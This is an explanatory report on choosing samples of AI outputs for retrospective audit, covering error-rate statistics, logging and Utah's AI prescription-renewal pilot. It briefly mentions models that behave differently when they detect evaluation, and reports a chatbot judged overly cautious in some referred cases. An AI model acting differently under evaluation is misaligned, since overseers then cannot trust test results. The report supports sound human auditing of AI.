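# Risk-based sampling of AI outputs for retrospective audit: how cases are chosen and what a sample can show

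## What a retrospective audit of AI outputs involves

In a retrospective audit of AI outputs, reviewers take past decisions, recommendations or documents from the system's records, compare each one with a standard, and correct those they find wrong. The audit nearly always covers a sample, because AI systems produce far more than people can read. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer where AI raises the number of weekly decisions from 1,000 to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. The insurer checks 10% of outputs, later perhaps 5%, and can still show a documented human review. The article criticises organisations for mistaking a reviewed sample for control over all the decisions, most of which nobody has read, but it does not object to sampling itself. How much a sample can show about the unread cases depends largely on how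 the auditors chose it.

An output is a single logged decision, recommendation, document or action from an AI system. *Article 12*, the record-keeping rule of the European Union's AI Act, relies on a similar definition, which lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Auditors have to decide where one output ends and the next begins. If a system summarises a claim, recommends refusing it and drafts the letter to the patient, auditors can count one output or three, and their choice changes the denominator of every error rate they calculate.

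The rest of this report uses an invented health insurer as its example. Its AI issues 100,000 decisions a month on claims and requests for treatment, and its reviewers can read 1,000 of them. The insurer sorts the decisions into three tiers by risk.

| Tier | Decisions a month | Share wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5,000 | 8% | 400 |
| Middle | 25,000 | 2% | 500 |
| Low | 70,000 | 0.2% | 140 |
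| All | 100,000 | 1.04% | 1,040 |

The insurer can count the decisions in each tier, but it needs an audit to learn about the figures in the two right-hand columns. A decision in the high-risk tier is 40 times as likely to be wrong as one in the low-risk tier, but most of the wrong decisions, 640 of the 1,040, are outside the high-risk tier.

### Prior approval, testing and audit

Under prior approval, a person reads an output before it takes effect and can stop it. The insurer would need a hundred times its present review capacity to check every decision this way. An audit starts after the insurer has sent its decision letter. It can reverse a refusal, but the patient may by then have gone without the treatment. The delay does let auditors see whether the patient appealed and what later tests found.

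Testing before release shows how a system performs on cases its developers or evaluators have assembled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons why good test results may not carry over into use. Most tests take place in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that incoming data shift over time and that users change their behaviour in response to the system. It also notes that developers can tune a product to a known test, and cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example.

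Tests have a known right answer for every case, which audits usually lack. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that in live use the true answer may come late or never, so hospitals use substitutes. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The most common method was to go back and compare the AI's results by hand with the radiologist's report, which was treated as the right answer. Most of the AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use, so the interviews describe early practice. Published evidence remains limited. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which followed a system in live use.

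### What the log must hold

Reviewers can judge an old output only if they can reconstruct the case from the log. They need the input as it stood at the time, including any documents the system retrieved and the instructions it ran under. For example, a reviewer who opens the current version of a patient's file may blame the AI for ignoring a scan that arrived a week after the decision. Reviewers also need the exact output, along with any reasons the system gave.

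The log should record the model version, settings and instructions in use. Otherwise, the insurer cannot tell whether errors in a sample came from the system it still uses or from one its supplier replaced halfway through the month.

The log needs to keep both the AI's original output and any human change to it, with the time of the change, so that auditors can tell whether an error came from the AI or from a person. Suppose a claims handler spots a wrong refusal and changes it to an approval. If the log keeps only the final decision, auditors will miss the AI's mistake and the system will look better than it is. If a handler instead changes a correct recommendation to a wrong one, auditors working from the same log will attribute the handler's error to the AI.

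The outcome, which comes last, is whatever happened after the output, such as a payment, an appeal or a later diagnosis. Outcomes are usually recorded in other databases weeks or months later, so each logged output needs an identifier that links it to its outcome.

In practice, these records are often incomplete. Rao and colleagues identify logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge, since one output may pass through several companies' systems. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed reported incomplete imaging data, including missing demographic details, which limits any check for bias. The radiologists also found it hard to get users to record AI errors consistently, because doing so adds to the workload.

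### The steps in order

The auditors first define the population, which is all the outputs they want to draw a conclusion about. For the insurer, this might be every decision that took effect in March. They also set the period the audit covers and decide how to treat awkward cases, such as test runs, duplicates and recommendations that staff overrode before anything reached the patient. How often to repeat an audit is unsettled, and Rao and colleagues list the best cadence for monitoring among their open questions.

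Next the auditors build the sampling frame, the list from which they will draw cases. The insurer's frame has one row per decision, with its date, tier and identifier. A decision that appears twice has roughly twice the chance of selection, so they remove duplicates. They then freeze the list so that no one can remove an embarrassing case after the draw.

A selection rule determines which rows the reviewers read. In a random sample, chance alone determines the cases, such as when a random-number generator draws 1,000 rows from the list. A risk-based sample favours cases that the auditors think are more likely to be wrong, or more harmful if wrong. The auditors should write the rule down in enough detail for someone else to repeat the selection. For a random draw, this includes the generator's starting number, or seed.

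The reviewers then read each selected case and judge the output against a standard, which the auditors need to choose before the reading starts. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's rate of false alarms differed by race and called it discriminatory. The developer replied that its scores met another test of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in each group. More cases would not have settled the argument, because the two sides were applying different standards. The insurer must likewise choose whether a refusal counts as wrong when it breaches the policy's terms or when a competent clinician would have approved the treatment. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell", and the auditors should count those answers.

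When an audit finds that an output was wrong, someone has to correct the case. If an insurer's system wrongly refused a claim, for example, the insurer reverses the refusal, pays the claim and tells the patient. Repairing the system is a separate task and often takes longer. Vadlamani and colleagues note that there isn't time to retrain the whole model when fixing a live system. A corrected case still counts as an error in the results, because the audit measures what the system did.

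The report then lists the population, the frame, the selection rule, the number of cases read and the verdicts. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends that insurers keep a similar history of what they sampled and why, what they found and what they changed. The reasons for choosing the sample are easy to leave out, but the findings mean little without them.

### Finding errors and estimating the error rate

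Suppose the insurer reports only that reviewers read 1,000 decisions and found 80 wrong. Given the true figures, 80 is the expected number if the reviewers drew all 1,000 at random from the high-risk tier. But it would be alarming if they drew them from the whole month's decisions, because a random sample of that size should contain about 10 wrong decisions.

The two draws serve different aims. One is to find as many harmful errors as possible so that the insurer can correct them. The other is to estimate the error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. Only 1,000 readings are available for both aims, and the tradeoff between the draws can be seen in the selection probability, an output's chance of being chosen.

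In the random draw from the whole month, every decision has a 1% chance of being selected. The reviewers find about 10 errors and leave about 1,030 uncorrected, but the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. Any one sample's rate will be somewhat above or below 1.04%, and a confidence interval shows how large that difference is likely to be.

When reviewers read only decisions from the high-risk tier, each decision there has a 20% chance of being selected, and the other 95,000 have no chance. The reviewers find about 80 errors, nearly eight times as many as they would expect in a simple random sample of the same size. The 8% error rate is accurate for the tier but nearly eight times too high for the whole system. The sample contains no information about the 640 errors outside the tier.

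The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run the two kinds of audit side by side, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. Its National Research Program examines roughly 15,000 tax returns a year, almost line by line. The IRS groups taxpayers into strata by income and the tax credits they claim, then picks returns at random within each stratum. It uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one estimate put at $441 billion. Separate operational audits aim to collect money, so they concentrate on returns that a risk score marks as likely to need a large adjustment. The IRS does not use their results to estimate how much income individuals misreport.

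Critics of the IRS's random audits say they burden honest taxpayers and miss areas where the agency already knows people cheat. The IRS has been doing fewer random audits. The objection has some force for tax audits, which are an ordeal for the taxpayer. It is weaker for the insurer, whose reviewers can read a file without troubling the patient, so the audit mainly takes up their own time. Random audits also help the IRS search for errors, because it builds its risk score from their results. An insurer that read only its high-risk tier would have no good way to discover that it had drawn the tiers badly.

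The insurer can also treat its risk tiers as strata and sample at random within each, taking a larger share from the high-risk tiers. Every decision then has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the insurer can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each sampled case by the number of decisions it represents.

### Cases missing from the log

All of this assumes that the sampling frame contains the whole population. An output that was never logged cannot be selected, whether the sampling is random or risk-based, and reading more of the logged cases does not change that.

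Suppose that 1,000 of the insurer's high-risk decisions pass through an outside supplier's portal that does not write to the log, and that 200 of them are wrong. The frame then lists 99,000 decisions with 840 errors. Even if the insurer read every listed decision, it would report an error rate of 0.85% instead of 1.04% overall, and 5% instead of 8% for the high-risk tier. The audit would give the 200 patients whose wrong decisions were not logged no chance of a correction.

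There is often reason to think that cases missing from the log differ from the rest, because logging tends to fail when something else has gone wrong, such as a crash, a timeout or a case that staff had to finish by hand. Leaving these cases out can then distort the estimated error rate. If they resembled the rest, the estimate would change little, but their errors would still go uncorrected. Incomplete records cause similar problems. A reviewer who has the output but not the input cannot reach a verdict, and if the auditors replace that case with a readable one without reporting it, they remove it from the population just as if it had never been logged.

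The insurer cannot detect such gaps from the log alone. It needs an independent count, such as the number of letters sent or claims paid, to compare with the number of rows. The insurer also cannot match an appeal's outcome to the original record if it deletes its logs after six months and the appeal ends in the eighth month.

### Rules on logging and later review

Several rules now call for logs or later review, though some have yet to take effect. *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep these logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include risk assessment and pricing in health insurance,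 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 72* requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The postponement does not name that article, but it covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so the monitoring duty will have little practical effect before those dates. The Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023. It takes effect state by state, and 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by early 2026 (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*). According to Insurance Thought Leadership, the bulletin ties controls to the potential harm to consumers and says regulators may ask insurers for records of monitoring and auditing. Twelve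 states have been piloting a tool for such examinations, which NAIC (2026) scheduled for possible adoption in November. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, leaves decisions on medical necessity to licensed clinicians and requires health insurers to review their AI tools' performance and outcomes periodically. The state's insurance department is also surveying insurers on their use of AI, with replies due on 30 December (Insurance Journal, 2026, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*). None of these rules prescribes a sampling method or a number of cases to read.

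## How many cases to read and what a clean sample proves

To decide how many cases to read, auditors usually start with a simple random sample, because they can do the arithmetic by hand and use the result as a baseline for comparing other ways of choosing cases. The arithmetic assumes that reviewers judge each case correctly and that one wrong decision does not make another more likely, though neither assumption quite holds in practice.

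### How far a sample's error rate can stray

Suppose a share p of all the insurer's decisions is wrong. If each decision scores 1 when wrong and 0 when right, the average score is p. A wrong decision's score is 1 − p away from that average, and a right one's is p away. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

When the draws are independent, their variances add up, so the number of errors in n readings has a variance of np(1 − p). The sample's error rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical gap between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population:

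standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the insurer, p is 1.04% and n is 1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points. The reviewers should expect about 10 errors, but in about 96 samples out of 100 they will find anywhere from 5 to 17. The reported rate could be 0.7% one month and 1.4% the next even though the system has not changed.

The standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, so the insurer has to read four times as many cases to halve it. A thousand readings are enough to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one, but far too few to tell 1.0% from 1.2%. The insurer needs almost 40,000 readings to estimate the rate to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence.

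### An exact interval

The auditors do not know p, only that they read 1,000 decisions and found, say, 10 wrong. A common shortcut is to put the observed 1% into the formula and go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of 0.4% to 1.6%. This works well when errors are plentiful but badly when they are rare. If the reviewers find no errors, the shortcut gives a standard error of zero, as if the sample had proved that the system never makes errors.

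The exact method goes back to the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of finding k errors in n independent readings:

P(k errors) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The auditors calculate how surprising their result would be under different values of p. The upper limit is the error rate that would produce 10 errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate that would produce 10 or more only 2.5% of the time. For 10 errors in 1,000 readings, these limits are 0.48% and 1.83%, so the month's 100,000 decisions might include about 480 to 1,830 wrong ones.

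Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval. It extends further above the observed 1% than below it because an error rate cannot be negative. It is also slightly conservative, meaning it contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples and usually in slightly more.

### When reviewers find nothing

If the share of wrong decisions is p, one random reading has a chance of 1 − p of turning up a correct decision, and n readings have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all being correct. To see what a clean sample rules out, the auditors look for the error rate at which so lucky a draw would happen only 5% of the time:

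(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. This gives the "rule of three", which says that if n random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk on the high side. The two-sided interval described above puts only 2.5% there and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n, so an audit should state which one it uses.

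Suppose the insurer's reviewers read 1,000 random decisions from the low-risk tier, where 140 of the 70,000 are wrong. They have about a 13% chance of finding no errors. If that happens, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or about 210 wrong decisions in the tier. The true figure of 140 falls within that bound, but a manager who took the clean result to mean the tier had no errors would be mistaken.

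Auditors can use the same equation to find how many cases they must read to have a good chance of seeing at least one error. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The table gives the minimum n for several error rates and for other levels of certainty.

| Error rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
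| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When an error is ten times rarer, reviewers have to read about ten times as many cases to have the same chance of finding it. The insurer's reviewers can read 1,000 cases a month, which is ample for finding an error that affects one decision in a hundred. If an error affects one in ten thousand, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one example, though about ten would occur that month.

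Finding one error is also a much weaker result than measuring the error rate. If reviewers read 299 cases and find one wrong, the exact confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%.

### A detection table for AI research

Except for the 95% column, the top three rows of the table match figures that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates for a different kind of audit. The paper's concern is that staff at AI laboratories approve more AI-written code and experiments than they can understand. It proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work.

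Each of these audits takes days of preparation and a long meeting, so only a small number can be done. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if 25% of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits per quarter give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, which then triggers closer scrutiny. That is reasonable for the problem they have in mind, a systematic loss of understanding across an organisation. But if only 5% of contributions would fail, the same 17 audits would have a 58% chance of catching a failure, and if all 17 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 16%.

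They advise auditors to choose some contributions at random, or at random within each organisational unit, so that the results can show a trend. Auditors can choose others for their importance or novelty, or because automated measures suggest that no human looked closely. The lower the failure rate, the more auditors need such cues to find problems early. They may drop a contribution they picked themselves if the preparation satisfies them that it is low-risk or well understood. But they must carry out any audit chosen under a random or coverage quota, because otherwise the random part would gradually become another judgement sample.

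Bodkin and colleagues state that their table assumes random selection and independent failures. Independence is doubtful in a laboratory where one team may produce many contributions with the same tools and habits.

### Why the percentage matters so little

Organisations often set their review quota as a percentage of cases. But the standard error and the rule of three depend on the number of cases read, not the population size, so a 10% sample of a small population can be weaker evidence than a 5% sample of a large one.

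An office that issues 200 decisions and checks 10% of them reads 20 cases. If all 20 are clean, the upper bound on the error rate is still near 14%. A larger office that issues 10,000 decisions and checks 5% reads 500 cases. If all 500 are clean, the bound is 0.6%. The larger office checks half the percentage, but its bound is less than one-twentieth of the smaller office's.

Population size has a small effect on precision because reviewers do not read the same case twice, so each case they read leaves fewer to be uncertain about. The standard error for a sample of n cases from a population of N is therefore multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), the finite population correction. When the insurer reads 1,000 of 100,000 decisions, this factor is 0.995. If it read 1,000 of 10 million decisions instead, the factor would be almost exactly 1, and the estimate of the error rate would be almost as precise.

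The correction matters once the sample is a large part of the population. For the sample of 20 cases out of 200, an exact calculation lowers the bound only from 14% to 13%. But if the small office read 150 of its 200 decisions and found no errors, the bound would be 1%, half of what the rule of three gives. The insurer that wanted its estimate to be within 0.1 points would need about 28,000 readings instead of almost 40,000, because it would be reading more than a quarter of the month's decisions. An office that reads every case has no sampling error.

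The percentage of decisions read does determine what share of the errors gets corrected. With 10 million decisions and the same 1,000 readings, the insurer would know its error rate just as well but leave about a hundred times as many patients with a wrong decision.

The relevant n is the number of cases read in the group the conclusion is about. A random sample of 1,000 from the insurer's whole month contains only about 50 high-risk decisions. If 4 of those 50 are errors, the exact interval for the high-risk tier's error rate runs from 2% to 19%. An audit that estimates the overall error rate precisely may therefore show very little about one tier, hospital or drug.

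### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah's audit plan for an AI prescription chatbot uses both fixed numbers and a percentage. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask the chatbot, from Doctronic, to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The state waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

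The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the review plan. In phase one, licensed physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it goes to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5–10% of all processed renewals each month. The agreement also provides for a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to a physician. An AI grader, a second model that scores outputs for likely errors, is to check every patient interaction.

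The table shows what each phase can establish statistically, assuming one renewal per patient. Phase three depends on volume, so it appears twice, once at the average of 257 requests a month that Doctronic received up to September 2026, and once assuming the service grows to 10,000 a month.

| Review | Renewals read | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1% | Chance of seeing an error that affects 0.1% |
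|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| Phase two | 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99% | 63% |
| Phase three, 10% of 257 | 26 a month | 11% | 23% | 3% |
| Phase three, 5% of 10,000 | 500 a month | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |

Phases one and two have no sampling error for the patients they cover, because physicians read every decision. The bounds apply to later patients, and only if those patients resemble the first 1,250. Only phase one, which is a form of prior approval, can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient.

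Neither phase can show much about individual drugs. If a drug makes up 1% of renewals, the physicians would see it two or three times in phase one and about ten times in phase two. Ten clean cases leave an upper bound of 26%, so a fault in how the AI handles one uncommon drug could easily go undetected in both phases.

At the pilot's actual volume, phase three is by far the weakest, because reading 5–10% would mean only 13 to 26 cases a month. The reviewers could pool the months, and a year of 26 clean cases a month would lower the bound to about 1%, provided that neither the system nor its patients changed during that year. Setting a minimum number of cases each month, as well as a percentage, would prevent the review from shrinking when there are fewer cases.

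### What the agreement leaves open

The agreement calls for a "structured sampling approach" but does not specify how the physicians should pick the 5–10%. A separate clause requires Doctronic's monthly reports to include excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful uses, without setting a number.

Officials and the company have since described the plan as random. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, mentions "random sampling of the AI outputs" in phase three. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, that 10% of later interactions would be randomly sampled. The bounds in the table apply if the company does sample at random, but not if its physicians choose the cases that look most worrying or those with the tidiest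 records.

Accounts also differ on what the 250 covers. The agreement applies it to the first 250 patients in the whole system, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Nolan reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also gives 250 for each group of medicines.

The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. With 250 reviews per class, physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals before issue, and a clean result would put the bound for each class at 1.2%. With 250 reviews in total, spread evenly, each class would get about 28, and a clean result would put the bound at 10%.

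According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. Reviewing 100 cases instead of 1,000 would raise the clean-sample bound from 0.3% to 3%.

The agreement also sets no pass mark for moving from one phase to the next, though it lists what Doctronic must measure in each, including how often physicians agree with the AI. The Department of Commerce's letter requires "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement.

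### What the pilot has found so far

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which it cited in its proposal to the state. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and the study found no clinical hallucinations, meaning invented medical content. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Urgent-care visits also differ from prescription renewals, so the 99.2% did not show how often physicians would agree with the AI's renewals.

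In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

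The 9% is therefore not an error rate in the usual sense, since a physician who asks for a blood test has not judged the renewal wrong. A second physician reviewed these cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved. The second review could only raise the approval rate from 91%, because nobody rechecked the approved cases.

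Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommendations, 91% agreement would have an exact 95% confidence interval of 84% to 96%. With 1,000 recommendations, the interval would be 89% to 93%.

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials do not show whether the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it does not, a reviewer who reads only the AI's record may miss the same problem the AI missed, and reading more cases would not help.

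On 22 October, the radio station KUER published later data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier five-month results. The two figures probably have different denominators. For instance, the earlier results may not have counted requests that the AI turned away because it could not match the person's identity or prescription label.

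Ten volunteer clinicians have been reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals they reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed, so the rate is unknown. Thirteen would be about 2% of 600 renewals but 13% of 100. The 13 cases do show that the AI made recommendations that two physicians thought unsafe. About three months after launch, a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

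The pilot has moved more slowly than the company expected. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic hoped to switch to fully automated refills soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in phase one, and Nonalgorithmic's article of 19 November does not name the current phase. The request numbers do not show whether 250 applies to the whole system or to each class, because many patients return for a second or third prescription, so fewer than 600 completed renewals might come from only a few hundred people.

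Doctronic has also said that there have been no adverse events. Even if patients had reported every harm, finding none in 600 renewals would leave an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of harmful renewals. The company told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients might use the service in its first year. With a harm rate of 0.5%, 20,000 renewals could include 100 harmful ones. The bound also applies to the AI and its reviewers together, since in phase one a physician had to approve each renewal before the pharmacy received it.

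## Choosing cases by clinical harm or money at stake

In a simple random sample, a refused cancer operation has the same chance of selection as a refused pair of spectacles. That works for estimating the error rate, but auditors review many decisions where a mistake would do little damage. If they want to remedy as much harm as they can, they may instead choose cases by the clinical harm or money at stake.

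### Ranking cases by expected loss

An output's expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm it does if it is wrong:

expected loss = chance of error × harm if wrong

Suppose the insurer's AI has ruled on a transplant, where a wrong decision would cost the patient $200,000, and on a course of physiotherapy, where it would cost $1,000. If the chance of error is 0.1% for the transplant and 5% for the physiotherapy, the expected losses are $200 and $50. Ranking by expected loss puts the transplant first, although the physiotherapy decision is 50 times as likely to be wrong.

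If every case takes the same time to read, working down this ranking covers the most expected loss for a given number of cases read. When reading times differ, the auditors should rank cases by expected loss divided by reading time. If the transplant file takes four hours and the physiotherapy file takes 15 minutes, the first covers $50 of expected loss per hour and the second covers $200, so the physiotherapy file now ranks higher.

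For a retrospective audit, the formula should include only the harm that a correction can still undo. If the transplant patient has since paid for the operation herself, the insurer can refund her, but if she has died, finding the error can only help later patients.

An audit that follows this ranking may seem to achieve little because it finds few errors. In 1,000 decisions like the transplant, reviewers should expect one error, worth $200,000, and they have a 37% chance of finding none. In 1,000 decisions like the physiotherapy, they should expect 50 errors, worth $50,000 in total. A manager who judges reviewers by the number of errors they find will push them towards the cases with less money at stake.

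The ranking is also only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and small chances of error are hard to estimate. Auditors would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the true chance of error for the transplant were 0.02%, its expected loss would be $40 and the physiotherapy would rank first. The auditors can recalculate the ranking with the highest and lowest plausible chances of error to see which cases stay near the top.

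A strict ranking, like reading only the high-risk tier, gives cases below the cut-off no chance of selection. The auditors can avoid this by drawing cases at random, with each case's chance of selection proportional to its expected loss. The transplant would then be four times as likely to be drawn as the physiotherapy, but either could come up.

### Building clinical severity tiers

Severity tiers record judgements about which harms are worse than others. For example, most clinicians could say that a delayed cancer diagnosis is worse than a delayed hearing test, though few would put a dollar figure on the cancer delay.

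To build its tiers, the insurer would first ask clinicians to list the ways each type of decision can be wrong, because a wrong refusal and a wrong approval can cause different harms. A patient wrongly refused a blood thinner may have a stroke, and one wrongly given it may bleed. A wrongly approved second wheelchair only costs money. For each error, the clinicians would then judge the worst harm that could plausibly follow, how soon it would come and whether a later correction could reverse it.

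They then turn these judgements into rules that a computer can apply to the log. One rule might put every request for a blood thinner within three months of a clot in the top tier. Two clinicians should apply the rules separately to the same hundred or so cases, and if they often disagree, the rules are too vague.

Expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its severity. The log should store the two separately, because a new model from the supplier may immediately change the chance of missing a stroke without changing how serious a missed stroke is.

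A common shortcut is to grade severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the grade by the chance of error. The grades rank harms, but they do not measure how much worse one is than another. If a week's delay is grade 2 and death is grade 5, a 2% chance of the delay scores 0.04 and a 0.5% chance of death scores 0.025, so the delay ranks higher. To avoid this, the clinicians have to estimate how many week-long delays are as bad as one death. Many people find that comparison distasteful, but multiplying the grades also makes it, by treating one death as equal to 2.5 week-long delays.

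Clinicians are best placed to judge medical harm, though patients may point out harms that clinicians overlook, such as lost wages or months of pain while waiting. Neither the AI's supplier nor the managers who pay for the reviews should have the final say, since both gain when fewer cases are in the top tier. The insurer should set the tier rules before drawing the sample, so that nobody can move an awkward case to a lower tier afterwards.

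### When the AI's own output sets the tier

Severity is often easiest to score from the AI's output, which may already contain a diagnosis, a summary or an urgency label. But if the AI has missed something serious, a score based on its output will be too low.

Suppose the AI reads doctors' notes on 10,000 requests for scans and labels each request urgent or routine. In 100 of the requests, the notes describe signs of a dangerous condition, such as pressure on the spinal cord. The AI labels 90 of these urgent and misses the other 10. It also labels 200 harmless cases urgent. The insurer puts all 290 urgent cases in the top tier and reads every one, then reads 97 of the 9,710 routine cases, about 1%.

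In these 387 readings, the reviewers will find all 200 false alarms but will have a 90% chance of seeing none of the 10 missed patients. They would probably report that the AI is too cautious, even though it misses one dangerously ill patient in ten. If the insurer responded by raising the AI's threshold for labeling a case urgent, the AI would miss more of these patients.

The insurer can avoid this by basing severity on information that the AI did not produce, such as the treatment requested, the patient's age or the warning signs the referring doctor ticked. Suppose doctors ticked a warning sign on 2,000 of the requests, including 8 of the 10 that the AI missed. If the reviewers drew their 387 cases at random from those 2,000, they would have an 82% chance of seeing at least one of those 8. They would still need to review some of the other 8,000 requests, which include the remaining two.

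Later events, such as an emergency admission soon after a refusal, are also independent of the AI's label, but they come too late to help that patient. Each quarter, Utah analyzes the prescription renewals that its chatbot passed to a physician. This analysis has the same weakness as the urgency label, because it leaves out any renewal that the chatbot should have passed on but did not.

### Monetary unit sampling

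Financial auditors can usually measure the stakes in money, and they have a standard way of sampling by amount. *Audit sampling*, from the accountancy body ACCA, lists monetary unit sampling as one of five principal selection methods. This method treats each dollar, rather than each claim, as a sampling unit. Auditors select dollars at equal intervals and read the claims that contain them.

The draw uses systematic selection, which the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530 Audit sampling*, an older British edition of the international standard from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes for items of any kind. Suppose the insurer paid $50 million on the month's claims and wants 1,000 selections:

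1. The auditors list the claims with the amount paid on each and keep a running total, which ends at $50 million.
2. They divide $50 million by 1,000 to get a sampling interval of $50,000.
3. They pick a random starting point between $1 and $50,000, say $17,300.
4. They select the 17,300th dollar, the 67,300th, the 117,300th and so on to the end of the list.
5. They read the whole of every claim that contains a selected dollar.

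The first seven claims on the list might look like this:

| Claim | Amount paid | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $500 | none |
| B | $12,000 | $12,500 | none |
| C | $9,000 | $21,500 | 17,300th |
| D | $60,000 | $81,500 | 67,300th |
| E | $300 | $81,800 | none |
| F | $0 (refused) | $81,800 | none possible |
| G | $40,000 | $121,800 | 117,300th |

A claim's chance of selection is its amount divided by the interval. A $500 claim has a 1% chance, the same as in a simple random sample of 1,000 from 100,000 decisions, and a $5,000 claim has a 10% chance. Claim D is larger than the interval, so it contains at least one selected dollar wherever the auditors start.

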